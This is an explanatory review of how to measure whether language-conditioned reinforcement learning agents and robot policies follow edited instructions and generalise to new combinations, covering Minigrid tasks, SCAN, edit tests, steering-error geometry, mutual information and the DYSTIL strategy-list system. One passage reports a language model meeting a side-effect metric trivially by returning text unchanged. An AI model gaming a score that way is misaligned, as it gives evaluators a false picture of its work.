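# Steerability of language-conditioned reinforcement learning agents and their generalisation to new combinations of instructions

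## Agents that act on written instructions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for doing well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In the classic form, the reward alone defines the task. A language-conditioned agent also receives text, such as the instruction "open the red door" or a list of rules about how to behave, alongside the data from its cameras or other sensors.

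Agents that act on written instructions are attractive because rewriting a sentence takes far less effort than retraining a network. Whether the new instruction works depends on two properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Steerability is how closely changes in the agent's behaviour match changes in its instructions. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

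### A room with a key, a door and moving obstacles

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets up the problem as a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent picks again. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, describe a library of small tile worlds in which this loop is easy to follow. Each tile is empty or holds something, such as a wall, key or door. The agent has seven actions, including turning, moving forward, picking up an object and "toggle", which opens a door.

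For example, a room might combine two of the library's standard tasks and contain a key, a locked door, a green goal square behind the door, and a few moving balls. The state is everything that matters at one moment: where the agent is and which way it faces, where the key and the balls are, and whether the door is still locked. The agent usually observes only part of the state, a patch of seven by seven tiles, though many papers write *s* for both the state and the observation.

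Rewards are sparse here. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* task, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finished in 20 would receive 0.82. Picking up the key brings no reward, so an untrained agent has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it receives any. The balls come from the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* task, where a collision subtracts 1 from the reward and ends the episode.

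A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. When the agent is in front of the key, a well-trained policy assigns most of the probability to "pick up". The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17.

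### Adding text to the input

Minigrid observations include a line of text, the "mission", which for *Door Key* is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Treating this text as a separate input *l* gives a language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, l), which chooses actions based on both the current observation and the text. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, write the reward as r(s, a, l), so the same action in the same place can be rewarded under one instruction and not under another. Training then maximises the expected return over instructions drawn from some distribution. Instructions outside that distribution do not contribute to the average, so the objective does not specify what the agent should do with them.

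An agent that receives written instructions does not necessarily use them. In the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* task, the mission is "open the door" and the agent is rewarded for opening a locked door. According to the documentation, an agent can solve this task without relying on language. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Door* task has four doors, one on each wall, and the agent is rewarded only at the door whose colour appears in the mission, so an agent that ignores the text can do little better than guess.

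The moving balls raise the same problem less obviously. The mission in *Dynamic Obstacles* is "get to the green goal square", which doesn't mention collisions. Agents learn to dodge the balls because hitting one brings a penalty. If a trainer added "keep away from obstacles" to every mission, the agent would dodge as before and have no reason to connect the dodging with the words. To learn that connection, it needs training episodes with different instructions and rewards that depend on them.

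Instructions can also differ in whether they specify a task or how to do it. "Open the red door", an instance of the Farama Foundation's *Open Door* mission, names a task, while "Keep away from obstacles" concerns only how the agent does its task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call these what-level and how-level instructions in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. In their robot example, "put the carrot on the plate" is what-level and "grasp the carrot by its green end" is how-level. How-level instructions can also give a path to take or a useful fact about the scene.

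A strategy list is a written list of general rules about how to act, kept in the agent's input while it works. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) formalises something close to this, a set of one-sentence tips that do not add up to a step-by-step procedure and may each matter only at some stage of the task. "Fetch the key before going to the door" is useful at the start but not once the door is open, so an agent with a list also has to work out which rule applies now. The paper uses an earlier survey's distinction between language-conditional learning, where the text is part of the problem, and language-assisted learning, where the text helps but the agent could manage without it. A list of tips is usually language-assisted, so the agent can easily ignore it.

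### Rewards, demonstrations and robots

Training by reward requires an environment in which the agent can try things and fail. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions went better or worse than expected, and adjusts their probabilities, limiting how far one update can move the policy. When the reward depends on the instruction, an agent told to "open the red door" gets no reward for walking to the blue door, and it can learn directly from that failure.

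Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded demonstrations rather than earn reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the observation and the instruction. The recordings contain no penalty for disobeying the instruction. If every recording from a certain kitchen has the same instruction, the network can predict every action from images of the kitchen alone, so it can ignore the instruction without increasing its training error.

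Many projects combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. The usual order is behavioural cloning on a small set of expert demonstrations, then PPO, as Wang, McKeown and Ying (2025) describe in *DYSTIL*, a system that keeps a strategy list in its agent's input. In offline reinforcement learning, the setting of *DAIL*, the agent never acts during training and learns from recordings that include rewards.

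Much of the recent evidence comes from robots, and in particular from vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-and-language model that maps images and text to movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) traces the line from RT-1, which demonstrated instruction-conditioned robot learning on a large scale, through RT-2, which carried knowledge from web-trained models into robot actions, to the π0 family, which joins a vision-language network to a separate component for generating movements. (π0 is a model's name, not a formula.)

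Nearly all of these models learn by imitation. *LA4VLA* (2026) observes that most VLAs, whatever their architecture, pretrain on recordings that pair images, instructions and movements, and that it remains unclear whether the instruction is more than a weak conditioning signal alongside the images. Park and colleagues add that standard robot datasets use a single instruction for a whole episode. The text typically names only the task and stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries. Such data can teach a network to distinguish tasks, but it contains little information about how words should change a movement.

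This limits what we can conclude from VLA results about agents trained by reward. A VLA may ignore its text because of the recordings it was trained on, and a reward that depends on the text would provide a signal those recordings lack. But reward-trained agents don't necessarily do better. In *Unlock*, for example, an agent can earn the reward without using the text.

A general language model can act as a robot policy without robot training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. It averaged 22.48% success, against 19.34% for the best of 40 public robot policies. On a task called "stack blocks by language", it reached 40%, against 2.7% for the best public policy. But GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.88% with the same controls, and both language models received a written description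 of each task and its scoring stages that the robot policies did not get. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can act as a policy than that it follows instructions more closely than a vision-language-action model (VLA) does.

### Two questions, two tests

An edit test checks whether an agent's behaviour follows changes to its instructions. The experimenter keeps the agent's weights and the starting situation fixed, changes the words, and compares what the agent does. For example, changing "red" to "blue" in "open the red door" should send the agent to the blue door. If the agent also starts bumping into balls, that is a side effect, a change in behaviour that the edit did not specify.

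To find out whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, the experimenter has to decide in advance which combinations to leave out of training, and then test the agent on them.

Suppose the room has a red door and a blue door, and each instruction combines a door to open with either "keep away from the balls" or "take the shortest path". The agent trains on three of the four possible instructions, all except "open the blue door and keep away from the balls".

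One agent might work like a lookup table with a row for each of the three trained sentences. Its behaviour changes correctly when one of these sentences is swapped for another, so it passes an edit test on them. The table has no row for the fourth instruction, so the agent may fall back on the most similar trained sentence and take the shortest path to the blue door, straight past the balls.

Suppose an agent is rewarded in training for reaching the right door and penalised for collisions, regardless of any instruction about how to get there. It uses the colour word but always keeps its distance from the balls. It passes the held-out test by going to the blue door and staying well clear of the balls. If "keep away from the balls" is replaced with "take the shortest path", it behaves the same way and so fails the edit test. A high score on new combinations is therefore evidence that an agent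 follows the text only if misreading the text would have lowered the score.

New combinations matter because the number of possible instructions grows quickly. Six colours and three kinds of object give 18 versions of "go to the red ball", and joining two different ones with "before" gives 306. Xie and colleagues ran a small grid experiment with arbitrary numbers as instructions. Unlike sentences, these numbers have no parts to reuse, so the agent had to learn each instruction separately. They assigned each number at random to one of ten goal positions and trained an offline agent on 1,024 random recordings in total. Success was high with fewer than 16 instructions and dropped sharply as the number rose towards 512, when each instruction had about two recordings. Doubling the network's size did not solve the problem.

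### SCAN and the held-out "jump"

The best-known version of the held-out test for neural networks comes from work on language rather than agents. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) revisited an old argument that neural networks cannot combine concepts by rule as people do. For example, a person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump, and "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. They used recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. The networks were trained on the correct action sequences, with no reward or environment.

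What the networks could do depended heavily on what Lake and Baroni left out of training.

| Left out of training | Best accuracy on it |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
| Every compound command with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every compound command with "jump" | 1.2% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a random split leaves commands very similar to nearly every test command in the training set. Training on 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy. The last two rows differ even though, in both cases, the network saw the bare command many times and never saw it in a longer one. Left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice at producing them in context, whereas the jump action occurred only with the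 bare word "jump".

That test may be unfair. Lake and Baroni concede that a lone "jump" gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few compound "jump" commands to training. Accuracy on the remaining compound commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks did generalise, but gradually and with more examples than a rule should need. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" made odd mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left" wrong but "jump right and turn left twice" correct.

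*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that follow-up found considerably more generalisation but still concluded, like the original study, that the networks do not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) presents an architecture that does substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The 1.2% is a result for particular networks on a particular split, not an upper limit for neural networks in general.

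van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, brought SCAN-style commands to an agent trained with PPO. Their grid-world instructions include "go to the blue box twice before go to the yellow key", and visiting the objects in the wrong order earns nothing. Their generalisation test, however, put an object of an unknown colour or type into the room. That is a new part, which is a different demand from a new combination of old ones.

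In SCAN, the command is the only input, so a network that ignored it would get almost everything wrong. An agent also sees the scene, which is sometimes enough for it to pass the test without using the instruction.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal measures of steerability define what it means for an action to depend on an instruction, but someone still has to apply them to an agent. Comparing agents trained with and without a strategy list can show that the text speeds up learning or raises the score, but an agent that benefits in this way might still not respond when someone later edits the list. Experiments with game agents that receive instructions on how to play provide evidence about how-level text under reward training, a combination that the robot datasets mostly lack.

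Edit tests give the most direct evidence on steerability, and many recent ones involve robots trained by imitation. Tests on held-out combinations give the most direct evidence on compositional generalisation, provided the agent cannot infer the task from the scene alone. Studies of training coverage vary the number of combinations an agent sees in training, so they can show how many it needs before it starts to succeed on new ones. Evaluations of large general-purpose agents cover the systems people use, but outsiders can rarely check what the training data contained, and without that check nobody can be sure that a combination was new.

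## How steerability is defined and calculated

### Editing a strategy list

Suppose the agent in the room with the key, the locked door and the moving balls works from a list of three strategies: "finish within 25 steps", "fetch the key before going to the door" and "keep two tiles away from the balls". An edit test changes only this list. The table shows six kinds of edit, using the strategy about the balls as the example.

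| Edit | What happens to the item | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Add | It goes into a list that lacked it | Keep further from the balls |
| Delete | It comes out of the list | Return to whatever it does without the item |
| Replace | It becomes "keep two tiles away from the walls" | Keep further from the walls |
| Invert | It becomes "stay within two tiles of a ball" | Move closer to the balls |
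| Paraphrase | It becomes "leave a gap of two tiles around every ball" | Behave as before |
| Reorder | It moves to the top of the list | Behave as before, unless order shows priority |

An agent that ignores its instructions passes every paraphrase test, so these tests are informative only alongside edits to the instruction that should change its behaviour. Paraphrase tests are still useful because agents can react to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. *VLA Grounder* (2026) cites work in which adversarial paraphrases and irrelevant context made robot policies perform significantly worse on the same task.

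The order of the words in an instruction is sometimes part of its meaning. An and Ha (2026), in *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions*, told a robot to put a red, a green and a blue cube into a box in a stated order. Swapping "green" and "blue" keeps the same words, but the robot should then put a different cube in second. With a strategy list, the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether order affects the meaning.

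The correct response to a deleted instruction is harder to define. An agent no longer told to "keep two tiles away from the balls" hasn't been told to approach them, and if it loses reward for collisions, it has good reason to keep dodging. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on π0.5, a VLA trained by imitation, in 100 fixed scenes with several objects. When the instruction named a different visible object, the robot reached the right object in 72% of scenes, against 74% with the original instruction. When the instruction was removed altogether, the robot reached for some object every time and lifted one in 64% of scenes. Replacements alone would not have revealed that the instruction affected which object the robot chose but wasn't needed for it to start grasping.

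Inverting a sentence gives the clearest prediction, but the inverted sentence may be unlike anything in the agent's training. If the agent fails, the cause may be that it interprets new sentences poorly rather than that it ignores its text. Replacing an item with another that the agent saw in training avoids this problem.

The situation must also leave the agent a choice. Zhao and colleagues require every scene to contain at least two goals the robot could physically achieve, only one of which matches the instruction. In the room, this rules out starting states where the balls never come near the agent's route, because the agent would keep its distance from them whatever was on the list.

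### Keeping everything else the same

The starting state in an edit test has to include anything the agent remembers. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a driving policy trained by reward, saving the simulator's state and every car's memory partway through an episode. It then reruns the episode from that point with the same frozen policy but a different driving style, from cautious to aggressive. The style is a set of numbers rather than text, but the same procedure would work for a strategy list.

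Many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even if the edit had no effect. Suppose that at some step the agent goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, whatever is on its list. In two independent runs, it will choose different actions at that step 42% of the time.

Wei and colleagues solve this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each car at each step and using it in every rerun. In the example, the agent goes left if the number is below the probability of "left". Two runs with equal probabilities now always agree. If an edit lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4, the runs differ only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.7, which happens 30% of the time and so equals the drop in probability.

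Experimenters usually get shared randomness by giving both runs the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator. This also reduces the number of runs they need. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training text-to-video systems, gives the variance of an average difference between two conditions over *M* pairs of runs:

- Matched seeds: (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) ÷ M
- Independent seeds: (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ M

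Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the score under each condition, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If both standard deviations are 0.4 and the correlation is 0.75, the formulas give 0.08 ÷ M for matched pairs and 0.32 ÷ M for independent ones, so 100 matched pairs are as precise as 400 independent ones. Matching does not improve precision when there is no correlation, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out in a study of economic simulations. In an edit test, the correlation probably fades once the two runs diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to different situations.

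Setting one seed for the whole experiment may not give two agents the same episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two networks of different sizes. One draws more random numbers than the other during setup, which leaves the shared generator in a different state when the episodes are created. Something similar could happen in an edit test if a longer list led a language-model agent to write a longer plan, using more random numbers before the balls moved. Separate generators for the agent and the environment prevent this.

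Repeated runs from one starting state are also less informative than runs from new starting states. An and Ha tested their robot on 20 cube layouts, five times each, and in 65% of runs it completed an order left out of training. They resampled whole layouts, keeping each layout's five runs together, and got a 95% interval of 51% to 79%. Treating all 100 runs as independent would have given roughly 56% to 74%, which is too narrow.

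### Measuring the behaviour behind each item

Each item on the list needs its own measurement, including those the edit leaves alone. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy, usually between 0 (never shows the behaviour) and 1 (shows it as strongly as possible). Its measure of tailgating, for example, is the average probability that the car does anything except slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which it is close behind another car.

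The same approach can compare one action's probability under two observations. If the observation includes the text, the difference π(a | s, new text) − π(a | s, old text) measures how editing the text changes that probability at a single step. The experimenter can read both probabilities from the policy without running any episodes.

But fixed observations can miss the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues note that one driver may start to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres. A measure based on the 20-metre observation would wrongly suggest that the second driver rarely overtakes. Overtaking also requires several actions in sequence, as does fetching a key before going to a door. For items like these, it is simpler to run whole episodes and count how often the agent does what the item describes, although this takes more runs and gives noisier results.

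A low success count may reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to follow instructions. When Zhao and colleagues asked GR00T N1.7, another VLA trained by imitation, to pick up a particular kind of object, it reached the right one in 76% of scenes but lifted it in only 17%. Counting only successful lifts would wrongly suggest that the robot usually chose the wrong object.

Finding the instruction inside the network does not show that it controls what the agent does. An and Ha saved 19 moments when their robot, also a GR00T N1.7, had just placed the red cube and was supposed to pick up the green one. A simple classifier could identify green as the next target from the network's internal activity in all 19 cases. Yet seven of those runs failed, and in at least five of the seven the robot went for the blue cube.

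### Steering error, miscalibration and side effects

If each item is measured by one number, behaviour is a point in a space with one dimension per item. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues developed this approach for language models that rewrite text in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025). Their dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, but the geometry works equally well for an agent's behaviour.

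Let *b* be the behaviour before the edit, *t* the target the edit specifies, and *o* the behaviour observed after the edit. ‖x‖ is the length of the vector *x*, the square root of the sum of its squared components.

- Steering error is the distance between the target and what happened: ‖t − o‖.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, ‖t − b‖.
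- The side-effect score is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the change that actually occurred, ‖o − b‖. Chang and colleagues call this "orthogonality".

In an invented example, the experimenter starts with a list of two instructions, "finish within 25 steps" and "fetch the key before going to the door", and then adds a third, "keep two tiles away from the balls". Each instruction's score is the share of episodes in which the agent follows it.

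| | Finishes in time | Fetches key first | Keeps away from balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Requested | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Observed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The error t − o is (0.2, 0, 0.2), so the steering error is √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28. The requested change was 0.5 in the third number only. The agent fell 0.2 short, so its miscalibration is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Its rate of finishing in time also dropped by 0.2. The total change was √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.36, so the side-effect score is 0.2 ÷ 0.36 = 0.55.

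An agent that ignored the new item would have a steering error of 0.5 and a miscalibration of 1. If the agent moved towards the balls, its miscalibration would exceed 1. For a paraphrase, the requested change is zero, so miscalibration is undefined. The experimenter can then use only the steering error, which equals how far the behaviour moved.

An unresponsive agent can get a good side-effect score, because changing nothing causes no side effects. Chang and colleagues found that a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, returned the original text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests, and they describe this copying as a trivial way to minimise the score.

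They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on a version of the task that had only reading difficulty and formality, giving a higher reward for a smaller steering error. The average steering error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, and miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29. The side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, though the model had also stopped copying. When the reward covered only side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.03 but miscalibration rose to 1.46. This is evidence that a reward can train a system to follow its instructions more precisely, but the reward has to cover both the change the user asked for and what should stay the same.

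To apply these formulas to agents, someone has to turn words into a numerical target, and it is not obvious that "keep two tiles away from the balls" means 1.0 rather than 0.95. Chang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with "slightly" and "much", so they grouped scores into broad bands to avoid penalising models for ambiguous requests.

The target may also be impossible to reach. They assume it is achievable, which is reasonable for their rewriting task because each attribute can in principle change independently. But in a small room, staying away from the balls may require a detour that takes some episodes past 25 steps, however well the agent follows its list. The score of 0.55 does not distinguish unavoidable detours from poor instruction-following. To find out, the experimenter could train a separate agent directly on the combined target and see how close it gets.

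### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information needs no target at all, only the agent's action probabilities. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For an action *A*, an instruction *L* and a state *S*, conditional mutual information is

I(A; L | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, L)

The first term is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state but not the instruction. The second is what remains once they know the instruction too. The difference is how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action.

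Suppose the agent stands between a red door on its left and a blue door on its right, and the instructions "open the red door" and "open the blue door" are equally likely. The agent obeys 90% of the time. If we don't know the instruction, the agent is equally likely to go left or right, so the entropy of its direction is 1 bit. If we know the instruction, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The conditional mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

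| How often the agent obeys | Conditional mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

An agent that does the opposite of what it is told 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because the instruction predicts its action just as well. The score measures only how sensitive the agent is to the text, so an experimenter who wants to measure obedience must also report how often the agent chose the correct door.

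Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *ReSteer* on VLAs trained by imitation. They acknowledge that a policy can score highly when instructions push it towards different but wrong actions. They also propose dividing by H(A | S), which gives the share of the uncertainty about the action that the instruction removes. This helps to compare states where the agent's actions vary a lot with states where they vary little, but it still doesn't show whether the agent does what it was told. In the example, H(A | S) is 1 bit for both agents, so both still score 0.53.

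A low value is easier to interpret. If two instructions call for different actions and the agent's action probabilities are nearly the same under both, it can't be following both. Chen and colleagues therefore use low values to find states where a robot is unlikely to respond to a new instruction. This measure is easier to calculate than the one it replaces, their coverage ratio, which measures how widely a robot can switch between two tasks.

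Robot movements are continuous, so their probabilities can't be listed one by one. Chen and colleagues instead draw 32 samples of planned movement for each instruction and estimate the probabilities by smoothing over the samples. They use only the last action in each plan, relative to the robot's current position, because estimates over the full plan were less stable.

The average over states can be low even for an obedient agent. If an episode has 20 steps and the instruction matters at only one of them, an agent that always obeys scores 1 bit at that step and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.05 bits. *InfoBot* (2019) deliberately encouraged a similar pattern by penalising a reward-trained agent for using information about its goal, so that the agent would follow a default behaviour unless the information improved its reward enough to outweigh the penalty. It is therefore better to report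 the measure at the states where the instructions call for different actions.

The result also depends on which instructions occur in which states. *LangForce* (2026) points out that the measure cannot exceed H(L | S), the uncertainty about the instruction once the state is known. If every recording from one kitchen has the same instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and so is the mutual information in those recordings. To test the agent rather than its data, the experimenter should assign instructions at random in each state. The maximum is then 1 bit for two equally likely instructions and 3.3 bits for ten.

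### Why reward training can leave the text unread

Suppose that the agent observes the full state, and that neither its reward nor the way the room changes depends on the text. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return it can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The text does not appear anywhere in this equation, so the solution is the same for every strategy list. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q is optimal whatever the list contains, and it can ignore the list completely.

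This does not prove that training will produce such a policy. If two routes are equally good, an agent could use its list to choose between them without lowering its return. An agent built on a language model may also respond to text before reinforcement learning begins. But it earns no reward for continuing to do so, and if following an item lowers the return, training will push the agent to ignore that item.

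In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of learning from tips, the reward depends only on the state and the action, and the tips are extra information. Their experiments, however, use a game in which that information is necessary. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) generates new rules for each episode and describes them in a document, so an agent cannot memorise how the game works. The argument about Q no longer applies, because the agent must read to observe everything that matters.

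The agent's incentive to read the text is weaker when it can easily get the same information another way. Suppose a room has two identical doors and the text identifies the one with the goal behind it. If opening the wrong door ends the episode, an agent that ignores the text can succeed only half the time. If the wrong door only adds 10 steps, the incentive is much weaker. Under Minigrid's reward formula with a limit of 100 steps, an agent receives 0.82 for finishing in 20 steps and 0.73 for finishing in 30. An agent that guesses receives 0.775 on average, so reading adds only 0.045.

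The other exception is a reward that depends on following the text. The driving policy in *CounterPlay* learned its styles from this kind of reward, but with numbers instead of text. At the start of each training episode, every car receives a new set of numbers that represent its preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and speed. These numbers affect the car's reward and are also part of its input, so a car that ignores them will sometimes earn less reward.

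A reward meant to depend on the instruction may not do so in practice. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a model that scores robot behaviour, by changing the instruction and rescoring the same 3,584 attempts to open a drawer. An unrelated instruction made all the scores fall sharply, so the text did affect them to some extent, but they did not reliably reflect which drawer the instruction named. A second model, RoboReward-8B, did no better. Under "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to robots that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. Training on these scores would not reward a robot for distinguishing "top" from "middle".

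Even when the reward does depend on the text, an agent can ignore it if each room always comes with the same instruction.

For imitation learning, we can calculate exactly how much an agent loses by ignoring its text. Its lowest possible average error in predicting the action A, measured in bits, is H(A | S) when it uses only the state S and H(A | S, L) when it also uses the text L. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(A; L | S) in the recordings, which is close to zero when the instruction can be inferred from the state.

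*APT* (2026) tries to exploit this difference by training a robot policy on images first and adding language afterwards. Once the policy has learned what it can from the images, any further improvement has to come from the text. This order encourages the policy to use language, but it doesn't add information to the recordings. If the text explains very little about the demonstrator's actions, the policy still has little to gain from it.

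### Faster learning and control after training

Text can help an agent learn without giving anyone control over it later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between language-conditional and language-assisted learning, and notes that the two overlap. An agent may receive a sequence of instructions that it does not strictly need, but that helps it learn by dividing the task into parts or providing extra rewards.

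The strategy lists in Wang and colleagues' system illustrate this difficulty. A language model writes the strategies using expert demonstrations and estimates of which actions went better than expected, and the agent gradually internalises them as it trains. If it internalises them completely, the knowledge ends up in its weights, and deleting "keep away from the balls" from the list may not change how carefully the agent avoids them. Running the same edit test at several points during training would show whether the agent relied on its list at first and later stopped.

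Text can also shape the reward, so that the agent earns extra reward for behaviour that matches an instruction. This is meant to speed up learning, but Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) found in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* that agents with such rewards learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. They attribute earlier successes to weak baselines and identify rewarding partial matches as a flaw in the method.

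An agent can also be controllable even if it learns more slowly. An agent probably takes longer to learn *Go To Door* than to learn to walk to a door that never changes, but once it has learned the task, changing the colour in its mission changes where it goes.

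## Agents trained with a list of strategies in their input

DYSTIL, a system by Wang and colleagues, includes a list of strategies in a reward-trained agent's input at every step, and a second language model rewrites the list during training. The system is well suited to studying steerability under reward training because both the list and the agent's weights change many times. The published comparisons show that the list improves the agent's performance on its tasks, but they don't show how the trained agent would respond if someone edited the list.

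### How DYSTIL writes and revises its list

The system uses GPT-4o to write the strategies and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, to play the game. Training changes only Llama's weights. For each task, GPT-4o receives a description of the environment and five expert demonstrations, and it writes a numbered list of general rules.

Its first list for *Dynamic Obstacles*, the room with moving balls, had ten items, including "Advance when clear and safe", "Turn early when a wall is close" and "Minimize unnecessary rotations". Each heading was followed by a sentence or two of explanation. For the wall item, the explanation was that the agent should turn when a wall is one or two steps ahead.

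At every step, Llama receives text containing the possible actions, the list of strategies, the goal, the last two observations and actions, and the current observation. A converter describes the grid in sentences such as "you see a blue ball 1 step forward". The system doesn't have Llama write a reply, but converts the scores it assigns to the first token (word fragment) of each action name into probabilities. The actions have odd names like "left turn" because "turn left" and "turn right" would start with the same token. A small extra network, the critic, uses Llama's internal representation of the same text to estimate the agent's expected return.

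Training starts with behavioural cloning, ten passes through the five demonstrations with the list in the input. PPO follows, in rounds:

1. The agent plays 512 steps, and the system stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The system estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after that action than the critic expected.
3. GPT-4o receives the ten steps with the lowest advantage, the current list and the demonstrations. It can correct, add or delete items.
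4. The system makes two copies of the agent, one with the old list and one with the new list, and PPO updates both.
5. Both copies play test episodes. The one with the higher average return continues to the next round with its own list, and a tie goes to the old list.

Training lasts 10,000 steps, which is enough for about 20 rounds.

The PPO update in step 4 compares the new policy with the one that played the 512 steps. For each recorded action, let *r* be its new probability divided by its old one and *A* its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

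min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps *r* between the two limits. With a typical ε of 0.2, suppose an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit. Both copies of the agent learn from the same 512 steps, all played with the old list in the input, so the copy with the new list learns from choices that the new list had no part in.

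The best list for *Dynamic Obstacles* had 14 items, and the first five were unchanged from the starting list. Several of the added items describe behaviour that would be hard for an experimenter to count. For example, under "Blend observations with historical context", the agent should "sometimes reconsider" its next action. Another added item, about avoiding repetitive turning, mostly repeats "Minimize unnecessary rotations".

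The items can also conflict. In Wang and colleagues' sample input, the goal is in a corner, so an agent one step away and facing the goal has a wall two steps ahead. Under the wall item it should turn, but under another item it should move forward because the goal is directly ahead. The list doesn't specify which item takes priority, so any agent in that position would have to break one of them.

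### What the four tasks show

Wang and colleagues tested DYSTIL on *Dynamic Obstacles* and three tasks from BabyAI, a related library of grid worlds. In *Unlock Pickup*, the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and picks up a box. In *Key Corridor*, the agent has to find a key hidden somewhere in a set of rooms. In *Put Next*, it has to place one named object beside another.

The main comparison is with GLAM, an earlier method that trains a language model as a policy through reinforcement learning. The version in this experiment has the same model, input format and training stages as DYSTIL, but no strategies. The other two methods, ReAct and Reflexion, don't train the model. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds written reflections on earlier attempts. All four methods use Llama 3.1 8B to choose actions.

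| Success rate (%) | Dynamic Obstacles | Unlock Pickup | Key Corridor | Put Next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51 | 0 | 17 | 24 | 23 |
| Reflexion | 52 | 2 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| GLAM, cloning only | 13 | 4 | 40 | 18 | 18.75 |
| GLAM, cloning and PPO | 16 | 6 | 37 | 17 | 19 |
| DYSTIL, cloning only | 47 | 9 | 46 | 22 | 31 |
| DYSTIL, cloning and PPO | 65 | 10 | 56 | 32 | 40.75 |

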